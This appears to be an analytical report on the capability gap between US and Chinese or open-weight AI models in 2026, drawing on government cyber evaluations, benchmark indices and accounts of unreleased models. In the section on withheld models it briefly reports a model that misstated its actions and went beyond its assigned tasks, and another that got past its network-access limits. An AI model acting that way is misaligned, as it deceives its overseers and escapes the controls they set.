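### Did GLM-5.2 narrow the gap?

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and said its coding ability was between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. On cyber tasks, it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

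This is two months less than V4's eight, but CAISI had changed the tests. The published scores for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning, one of V4's weakest domains. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and V4 43.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. GLM-5.2 did score higher on the cyber challenges, at 39% compared with V4's estimated 32%. Some of the two-month improvement may be real, but CAISI's figures don't show how much of it came from dropping a test.

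CAISI made some choices that favoured Z.ai. In the mathematics tests it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. That drop is larger than the difference between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on any of the three tests, so scores this close to 100% are little use for ranking the two models. CAISI also ran an 8-bit version of the weights, which Z.ai itself seemed to serve, and repeated two of the company's results to check that the lower precision did not reduce performance.

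### Cyber tests by UK AISI

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag on two kinds of task. The first was a set of 70 short exercises, ranging from those a data analyst could manage to those that need over ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each exercise, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the leading models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

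The second kind was a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model must attack from start to finish. In one range, "The Last Ones", the attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in cyber tasks even when new.

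V4 was therefore further behind on long attacks than on short exercises. UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because a model can stall either because it lacks security knowledge or because it can't follow a long plan.

The overall estimated lag of 4 to 7 months was shorter than the 6 to 10 months that UK AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But the models that GLM-5.2 and V4 matched all came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. UK AISI does not claim that open models will match those jumps on the same schedule.

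### Kimi K3's exploits and network attacks

On 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched K3, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of the model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its main benchmark was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. The model receives a version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark covers 41 such flaws, and the score is the share of milestones the model reaches.

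| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | No figure | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Shen (2026) reports the 76% average in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

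K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models had done so in six and seven of ten. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average step reached is also hard to interpret because later steps take more work. TechInformed explains that they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so K3 had done less than half of the work when it reached step 17.

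UK AISI and CAISI did not name the American models behind the averages. On ExploitBench, they were probably stronger than GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, the models one commenter named on Hacker News (2026), a discussion site for programmers. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment had given GPT-5.5 41%, Opus 4.8 38% and Mythos Preview 57% on that test, so an average of 76% must come from stronger models unless the test changed a great deal within weeks. K3 scored about four-fifths as high as GPT-5.5, which was three months old, but this comparison between the two reports is rough because GLM-5.2 itself scored 21% in one and 24% in the other.

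The estimate of K3's overall cyber capability is the weakest part of the assessment because it relies on ExploitBench alone, whereas the institutes combined several benchmarks for every other model. If a developer had trained its model well on other security work but neglected browser exploits, the estimate would understate the model's capability. The institutes acknowledge that the estimate has an unusually wide margin of error.

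The evaluators ran a limited set of tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not explain. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so the evaluators could not run the model on their own servers, as CAISI had done with V4 and GLM-5.2. UK AISI planned to repeat its full set of cyber tests once the weights were out.

Another commenter on Hacker News suspected that the token limit, rather than K3's ability, held back its result on the network attack. K3 uses many tokens, and the commenter said that the limit of 100 million includes text the model rereads from its cache, making it equivalent to about 5 million elsewhere. CAISI's budget for V4 did treat repeated input differently, counting it at only 2% of the weight of output. The commenter is anonymous, but the objection is plausible, and a rerun with a higher limit would settle it. UK AISI had already conceded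 that its methods probably underestimate open models slightly.

### After July 2026

K3 appears to be the latest Chinese flagship on which either institute had published results by early December 2026. It was out of date by then, since Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* names K3.1 Pro as the leading Chinese model in late November.

CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 leading models on the questions. The test concerns how much a model would help a novice, so it provides little information about general capability.

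In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The warning is about hidden risks in using the models, and gives no reason to think that CAISI has overestimated or underestimated their capability.

### Criticisms of CAISI and its answers

CAISI's results are easy to distrust because of how officials have presented them. When the first evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees CAISI, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the phrase "adversary AI". CAISI's scores were less one-sided than Lutnick's statement. V3.1 was within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro and beat OpenAI's gpt-oss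 on six of the eight benchmarks in the December table.

CAISI has a stake in the result, since its tasks include helping to secure American leadership in AI. But it has also published findings favorable to Chinese models, such as V4's low cost and GLM-5.2's strength in cyber tasks. UK AISI, which answers to a different government, used its own exercises and also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. The two institutes work together, so this isn't fully independent confirmation, but their agreement makes it unlikely that CAISI's figure is badly wrong.

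Critics can also object that outsiders cannot repeat a private test. If PortBench happened to suit American models, neither DeepSeek nor anyone else could show it. In May CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench and of its statistical method. There is a good reason to keep the test private, though, because models adapt to tests that circulate widely, as Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop. Outsiders can also repeat most of the other tests, since V4's weights are public.

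The small number of benchmarks is a more serious problem, because CAISI's estimate that V4 lags by eight months depends heavily on three that it had recently added: PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on those three, and these were the only large gaps. Five of the other six benchmarks had already appeared in CAISI's 2025 tests. On those five, V4 matched GPT-5.5 once and never trailed it by more than 7 points.

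CAISI says it committed to the suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks based on their results. If so, it did not add the three tests because V4 did badly on them. It also had a legitimate reason to want harder tests, since the best models were close to full marks on the old mathematics and science tests. Eight of the nine benchmarks appeared again in the GLM-5.2 assessment, which suggests that CAISI didn't assemble them just for the V4 evaluation.

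However, the commitment does not make the mix of domains neutral. CAISI cares about cyber security and gave it a fifth of the weight, but a hospital or a law firm would choose different weights. The commitment also does not cover the American side of the comparison. CAISI tested the American models with safeguards disabled, which is the right way to measure what a laboratory can build. Customers cannot use the models in that form, though. For someone who wants help with an attack, the difference in usefulness between K3 and the public version of an American model may be much smaller than the gap in scores, or may even favour K3.

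### Why the scores do not measure compute

These tests measure how well a released model performs on particular tasks, with particular tools and a limited number of tokens. The θ in CAISI's formula does not measure compute. A laboratory can raise it with more chips, a better method, better data or a stronger teacher model, and readers cannot tell from the score which it used.

According to CAISI's figures, R1 solved 25.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 16.7% of those in Cybench. R1-0528, which is the same size and came out four months later, solved 44.6% and 35.5%. DeepSeek had given an existing model more post-training, but somebody who inferred compute from the scores might have concluded that it had trained a much larger one.

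80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) puts China's best models about six months behind America's, while the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI. The lag is much shorter than that difference in computing power would suggest, so neither figure is a good guide to the other.

A test result can help outsiders judge a laboratory's method if they know how much compute the laboratory used. V4-Pro's published size and token count imply about 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training, and the model scored 800 points. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, a difference within the margin of error. But OpenAI has not published GPT-5.4 mini's size or token count, so outsiders can't tell which company needed less compute to reach this level.

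## Why estimates of the gap disagree

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap for DeepSeek V4 is among the largest published in 2026. Other organisations put Chinese or open-weight models a few per cent or a few months behind. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a similar Intelligence Index. Stanford's annual AI Index found that the gap between the top US and Chinese models had "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, along with Artificial Analysis's November scores.

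| Date (2026) | Estimated gap | Measure | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 2.7% | Stanford's AI Index | Best US and best Chinese model |
| January to May | 4 months, or 8 points | ECI | Best open and best closed models |
| September | 3 to 6 months | Mozilla's estimate | Open-weight models and the frontier |
| Early October | 3% | LiveBench | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best model |
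| Mid-October | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier |
| Late November | 18 points | Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3.1 Pro (47) and Claude Fable 5.2 (65) |

### What a 3% gap on LiveBench means

Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence called DeepSeek's performance "comparable" to that of the leading American systems, The Business Times reports. His 3% is the difference between the two LiveBench scores as a share of the higher one:

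(83.4 − 81.1) ÷ 83.4 ≈ 2.8%

If the scores are roughly the share of questions each model got right, one can also compare the errors:

(100 − 81.1) ÷ (100 − 83.4) = 18.9 ÷ 16.6 ≈ 1.14

So DeepSeek's model made about 14% more errors than Anthropic's. The ratio of their odds of success is:

(83.4 ÷ 16.6) ÷ (81.1 ÷ 18.9) ≈ 1.17

On CAISI's scale, that is 27 points, about the same as the margin of error on one model's score.

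The percentage difference is the least informative of the three because it shrinks as a test becomes saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. In each of these invented cases, the weaker model makes twice as many errors as the stronger one:

| Weaker model | Stronger model | Difference in score | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 25% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 95% | 5% | 2.1 |
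| 98% | 99% | 1% | 2.0 |

A difference of one percentage point can still matter a great deal on long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets 98% of steps right will finish 36% of the time, and one that gets 99% right will finish 61% of the time.

Saturation probably doesn't explain all of the narrowing Lea found, from 15% to 9% to 3% within the year. If the best American score had been 83.4 throughout, those gaps would correspond to odds ratios of 2.1, 1.6 and 1.2. If it had been 75 at the start of the year, the first ratio would be 1.7. Either way, the best Chinese model moved closer to the leader on this test.

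CAISI's results for V4-Pro imply a far larger odds ratio, about 14, between that model and GPT-5.5. Both figures can be correct. They are about different models, since DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash five months after V4-Pro. The tests also differ, and an average score can hide a large difference in ability if few questions separate the models. Suppose that both models solve 80% of a test's questions and that neither solves another 16%, perhaps because those questions are faulty or extremely hard. On the remaining 4%, the weaker model solves 27.5% and the stronger one 84%, an odds ratio of about 14:

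80 + 4 × 0.275 = 81.1

80 + 4 × 0.84 ≈ 83.4

These are exactly the two LiveBench scores. LiveBench's questions may not divide in this way, but the averages alone can't rule it out.

### Preference, task success and domain

Some rankings measure which answers people prefer. Users choose between two answers to the same request, and each model gets a rating that predicts how often it will win. These ratings usually follow the chess system, in which 400 points multiply the odds by ten, as they do on CAISI's scale.

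China Daily does not name the measure behind Stanford's 2.7%. If the measure is a rating of this kind, the percentage has little meaning. A leader rated 1,500 would be 39 points ahead, and people would prefer its answers about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 to every rating would reduce the lead to 1.6%, but the predicted preference would still be about 56%.

Rankings based on people's preferences can also differ from rankings based on task success. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, reported that Kimi K3 ranked first in July on WebDev Arena, where models create web pages and people choose the more appealing one. On Artificial Analysis's index, K3 came third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but beat Fable 5 on only 12. People can judge well whether a page looks attractive, but they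 may not notice that its code is insecure or fails in unusual cases.

The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's list of its research, *Open-weight models*, includes a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. The list also includes the October result, which put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Tom's Hardware described this as a gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but Epoch AI's own summary limits it to cyber capabilities.

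CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on cyber tasks and six months behind overall, so cyber security is not always where Chinese models are furthest behind. The size of the gap may depend more on the difficulty of the tasks than on their subject. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research institute for information technology, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. That fits CAISI's results for V4, which was nearly level on science questions and far behind on long programming tasks.

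Public tests probably understate the gap. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public test scores. Contamination could have the same effect. Epoch AI's data could also overstate the gap, because they include runs of Chinese models on outside hosts such as Together and Fireworks, and scores would be too low if a host set up a model badly.

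### Open models and Chinese models

Epoch AI and Mozilla compare open models with closed ones, while Lea and Stanford compare Chinese models with American ones. The choice of comparison has made little difference so far, because the best open model has usually also been the best Chinese model. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which customers could use only through an API, scored 144.9 on the ECI, slightly less than one of Alibaba's open models, which scored 145.8.

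The lag of open models could stop matching the lag of Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen 4 is closed, according to Tom's Hardware. If a closed model became China's best, the lag of open models would overstate China's distance from the frontier. An American company could also release the best open model, which would reduce the lag of open models even if no Chinese laboratory had improved. This is already close to happening among small models. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, scored 20 on Artificial Analysis's index in November, level with Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B.

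### Four different lags from the same index

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag depends on what counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open model released so far and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous, and the lag grew to six months when they required the open model's own score to be higher.

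One can also convert the gap in points into months. Epoch AI found that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024:

8 points ÷ 14 points a year ≈ 7 months

Epoch AI itself compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same index therefore gives:

| Method | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open model not significantly worse than an earlier leader | 4 months |
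| Open model's score higher than an earlier leader's | 6 months |
| Gap in points divided by the frontier's usual pace | 7 months |
| Time OpenAI took to make the same gain | 8.5 months |

The estimate can change just as much depending on which frontier model's release date it is counted from. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). K2.6 was eight months behind counting from GPT-5, the older model it had matched, but only five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro, which had moved the frontier past K2.6's level.

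CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap for V4-Pro comes from a similar comparison with GPT-5, and DeepSeek released V4-Pro four days after K2.6. So CAISI and Epoch AI may disagree more about how to count the months than about how capable the best Chinese models were that April.

In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points. The increase to four months and 8 points is weak evidence that the gap had widened, because the 8-point figure has a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points and the earlier average covered almost three years.

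### Why a lag is not a forecast

How long a follower will need to reach the leaders' present level depends on its own pace, not on its lag, and drawing level with them also depends on theirs:

time to reach today's frontier = gap ÷ follower's pace

time to draw level = gap ÷ (follower's pace − leaders' pace)

If the leaders are 8 points ahead and gain 14 points a year, a follower that also gains 14 will reach today's frontier in about seven months, but by then the leaders will still be 8 points ahead. A follower that gains 18 will reach today's frontier in about five months and catch up with the leaders in two years.

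A follower's pace is hard to estimate from a few releases. Louie's *GLM-5.2 Closes Most of the Open-Weight Gap in Ten Weeks* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 40 on Artificial Analysis's index in April and that GLM-5.2 scored 51 ten weeks later. Claude Fable 5 was then at 60, so at that pace Z.ai would have matched it in about eight more weeks. But part of the 11-point gain may have come from work that Z.ai began long before it released GLM-5.1. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, the first closed model at its level, but also pointed out that Fable 5 was further ahead in capability than that short lag suggests.

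The lag also rises and falls with the release schedule. Suppose that a laboratory releases a model every six months and that each one is four months behind when it comes out. The released model does not improve while it waits for its successor, so its lag grows to ten months before the next release and averages seven:

average lag = lag at release + half the time between releases

If the laboratory released models once a year, its average lag would rise to ten months, even if each new model was still only four months behind at release. Moonshot and Z.ai reportedly faced delays in November 2026, so the measured lag could grow for this reason alone. Tom's Hardware estimates that it could reach nine months if safeguards against distillation slow the Chinese laboratories further, but doesn't show how it got that number.

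### From 3% to 28% in under two months

In early October, Lea's 3% was the smallest gap that Bloomberg Intelligence had recorded. In late November, Artificial Analysis had Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. Calculated in Lea's way, that gap is 28%:

(65 − 47) ÷ 65 ≈ 28%

Much of this change comes from using a different test for each figure, rather than from the models' progress. The two tests also rank different Chinese models first. China Daily noted in October that some Qwen, GLM and Kimi models scored above DeepSeek's on Artificial Analysis's index, although DeepSeek led the Chinese models on LiveBench.

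Artificial Analysis had also changed its method in the weeks before the November scores. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added benchmarks, which include Omniscience, a measure of how often a model makes things up. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable, so the drop from GLM-5.2's 51 in June to K3.1 Pro's 47 doesn't mean the best Chinese model had become worse.

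Part of the increase was real, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and other American companies had also improved their models. Scoring June's leading models, Fable 5 and GLM-5.2, on the new version of the index would show how much the gap really widened. They were 9 points apart on the old version. If they were still about 9 points apart on the new one, newer models would account for most of the increase to 18, but if they were 15 apart, the new method would account for most of it.

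### Which estimate to use

A company that wants to replace an American model with a cheaper Chinese one should care most about how well the model does on the company's own tasks and how much each finished task costs. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2026) consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue, but say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. A model can be good enough for such a company even when the leading models are still well ahead.

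Usage figures provide some support. On OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens in the 30 days to 7 October, more than any other model. But OpenRouter's ranking is a poor measure of capability, because a cheap model attracts work that nobody would pay to run on a leading model, and large customers can bypass the platform by buying directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

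The risk from dangerous capabilities depends on whether a model can do a particular harmful thing. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker can use such a model even if it is half a year behind the best. UK AISI put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, and treats it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Defenders should therefore plan around the shortest plausible lag on the day of a release, since the average includes months when attackers already have the model.

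A broad index is a better measure of a laboratory's general position than a single test, especially if it includes hard and private tasks. For the spring of 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of six months is probably better than its estimate of four, because the four-month estimate treats an open model as equal to one that usually beats it. Six months is also close to the seven months implied by the gap in points, and the bias of public tests suggests that the true lag was, if anything, longer.

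## What laboratories choose not to release or report

The six-month estimate compares models that outsiders can use. A laboratory's internal models can be well ahead of these, because a company usually tests a model for weeks before selling it and may have begun training a better one by then. For example, OpenAI began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company had been training a "significantly more capable" model since 28 August, so Astra was only a lower bound on what OpenAI could do, even on the day of its release.

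### Models that American laboratories have held back

Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but offered access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cyber security. The main reason for the restriction was that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and build attacks on them by itself. Willison (2026) accepted that reason in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

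At least in this field, the model was far ahead of what Anthropic sold to the public. On CAISI's exploit-development test, it scored one and a half times as high as Opus 4.8, a newer model that anyone could buy.

In June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. A customer who tested Fable 5 on cyberattacks would therefore learn more about the safeguards than about what Anthropic can build.

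OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model sometimes misstated what it had done and went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. These problems concern the model's behaviour, so the decision is only weak evidence that GPT-6.1 was much more capable than the public version.

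The best evidence of a large difference between released and unreleased models is the model that OpenAI was training when it released Astra. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, OpenAI's system produced a proof that it can. In October the company published 722 manuscripts from the same model. On 29 November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described the model as unavailable to the public.

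Outsiders usually have to take a company's word for what an unreleased model can do. Mathematical proofs are an exception because outsiders can check them without using the model. OpenAI supplied the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written paper, although Hansen thinks the code contains a solution.

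The October collection is less certain. Only about 42% of its main results had Lean versions, according to Infobae, and OpenAI withdrew three papers within two days because of a significant error. OpenAI disclosed less about a result on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the result on 10 November, but that the company had still not shared the 1,147-page written proof.

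These results set a lower bound on OpenAI's internal frontier in mathematics, but they don't show how reliable the model is. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems and published results in 372 groups, without listing the failures. Willison (2026) had made a similar complaint on 1 August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, about ten results from an internal version of Astra. The model's lead may also be smaller in other subjects than in mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning is unusually effective as a result.

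| Model | In internal use by | Wider release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April, selected partners only | 42 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 | 3 September, selected customers first | At least 33 days |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 1 September 2026 | None by 29 November | At least 89 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | None |

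The delays may grow. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that in late November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some of their unreleased models might never reach the public. Neither company had announced such a decision. Safety concerns can also slow development inside the laboratories. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model got past the limits on its network access, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

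### Do Chinese laboratories hold models back?

DeepSeek has used an unreleased model internally, at least briefly. It was using an R1-series model to help train V3 at least three weeks before it published R1's weights, although scores for a preview version were already public. It can hardly have held V3 back at all, since it finished training the model in December and released it that month.

Sixteen months passed between DeepSeek's releases of V3 and V4. DeepSeek released several other models in that time and reportedly suffered a training failure, so the gap alone doesn't show that it held back a finished V4. To calculate how long DeepSeek held V4 before release, outsiders would need to know when its training ended. V4 also learned from unreleased specialist models, any of which could be better than V4 in its own subject.

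Moonshot said it would release K3's weights 11 days after the launch. Until then, outsiders could use the model but not inspect it, so Moonshot was not hiding its capability. The launch dates do not show how long its staff had used K3 beforehand.

Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 was still unfinished in late November 2026. The Business Times reports that Z.ai had hoped to finish training it by the end of the year. An unfinished model can be a laboratory's best, as OpenAI's mathematics model was when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem. GLM-5.5 may therefore already have been more capable than GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released that month.

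None of this is evidence of a finished Chinese model far stronger than the public ones, or of a separate state programme. But the people who spoke to Reuters about Moonshot and Z.ai were discussing commercial releases and chip supplies, so they had little reason to mention either. A state programme would not need to publish a model or serve customers, so weights, prices and outages would not reveal it.

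How much the lack of reports should reassure anyone depends on how likely a report would be. Suppose that an observer starts with a 50% belief that a withheld model exists. If such a model had a 90% chance of becoming public knowledge, silence should reduce the belief to 9%:

0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

If the chance was 20%, the belief should fall only to 44%. Outsiders know about the American cases mostly because the companies announced them or employees talked to reporters. A Chinese laboratory might not announce such a case, and its employees might not talk to reporters. Disclosure from a state programme might be even less likely.

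Some companies have practical reasons not to hold back a finished model for long. Moonshot rents much of its computing power and needs income from customers, so leaving one unreleased would be expensive. DeepSeek has High-Flyer's money and could afford to wait longer.

### How holding times change the lag

The lag between public models equals the lag between internal ones only if both sides hold their models for the same time. Otherwise:

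internal lag = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

Suppose that the leader finishes a model in January and releases it in July, after holding it for six months. The follower releases an equally good model the next January, having finished it in December and held it for one month. The public lag is six months, but the follower reached that level 11 months after the leader. If the holding times are reversed, the internal lag is only one month:

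| Leader's holding time | Follower's holding time | Public lag | Internal lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 6 months | 11 months |
| 1 month | 6 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

The known delays before American laboratories release their models are mostly one to three months. If those are typical, and Chinese laboratories release models as quickly as DeepSeek released V3, a public lag of six months would mean an internal lag of about seven to nine months. But a single Chinese model from 2024 is weak evidence for that correction, and the companies may delay their best models longest.

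A change in how long leading laboratories hold models before release can also look like progress by their rivals. If the American leaders began holding models for six months instead of one, the public lag would shrink by five months even if no Chinese laboratory had become faster. The gap in public rankings from autumn 2026, when OpenAI shelved one model and was still working on releasing another, could have narrowed partly for this reason.

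### How the same weights can do more

A model's test result depends on how much computation it uses, which tools it has and which round of training it has been through. Changing any of these can raise the result without a new base model.

More computation helps most when someone can recognise a correct answer. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, a test that allows one attempt will almost always record a failure. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

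1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Running the model for longer can have a similar effect. In a 2025 interview with Scientific American, an OpenAI researcher said that letting an experimental model work for hours instead of minutes had produced "surprising gains".

OpenAI used about 130 billion output tokens on the Navier–Stokes proof. DeepSeek's whole service generated 168 billion on the day in February 2025 for which it published figures. UK AISI and CAISI had allowed Kimi K3 100 million tokens for each attempt at their network attack, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI used on the proof. Nobody knows whether K3 would have improved much with a limit anywhere near OpenAI's total, and the test could not have shown whether it would.

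Most of OpenAI's later results needed much less computing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports, citing Scientific American, that a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all of them. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents could also run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. The group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents working at once. OpenAI's staff used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, the staff also replaced the model with a version that had received more training. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI could do with the model, its software and its chips together, and it would be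 hard to say how much each contributed.

Further training can help just as much. DeepSeek used it to turn R1 into the much stronger R1-0528 without changing the model's size. Anyone with the chips and skill can attempt the same with an open-weight model, so a company with more computing power than Moonshot might get more out of K3 than Moonshot can.

### Who gains from a misleading figure?

A Chinese laboratory that used restricted chips has a reason to leave them out of its reports, since naming them could expose its suppliers and cut off future access. A low chip count also makes its engineers look more skilled, which may attract investors. Both motives favor underreporting compute, so a surprisingly low figure deserves more suspicion than a high one.

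Recruiting can give a laboratory a reason to emphasise how much compute it has, because researchers want access to large clusters. DeepSeek advertised tens of thousands of GPUs to job applicants, but in its V3 report it stressed how much it had achieved with 2,048. Both statements could be true, but in each DeepSeek emphasised what its readers would find impressive.

Claims about chips also affect export policy. Reports of excellent results from a few weak chips suggest that export controls are futile, while complaints of shortages suggest that they work. Liang Wenfeng's remark that the chip embargo was DeepSeek's real problem is somewhat more credible because it could have encouraged Washington to keep the controls, though he may also have been hoping for help from Beijing. The insiders who predict a long delay for Kimi K4 may be describing a real shortage, but their prediction could also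 reassure American officials that stricter rules are unnecessary.

Lying about the capability of open weights is much riskier for a laboratory than lying about GPU-hours, failed runs or unreleased models. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat the laboratory's tests on open weights, as CAISI did with one of DeepSeek's scores for V4, whereas exposing the other lies takes a leak or an investigation. Moonshot could have exaggerated K3's abilities at launch, but outsiders were due to receive the weights 11 days later, and developers were already trying the model through Moonshot's service. Z.ai and MiniMax also have reason to be careful with their spending figures because they are listed in Hong Kong, where companies can face penalties for misleading investors.

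American companies have their own reasons to influence what outsiders believe about their models. A company that withholds a model as too dangerous also advertises the model's power, though CAISI's score supports Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview. OpenAI began working on the Millennium Prize problems after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of them. It later connected the rumours with an Anthropic employee and a mathematician at New York University. Rivalry therefore probably helped prompt OpenAI to reveal a model that it had been training for only 11 days. Without a competing result, outsiders might have learned about the model much later.

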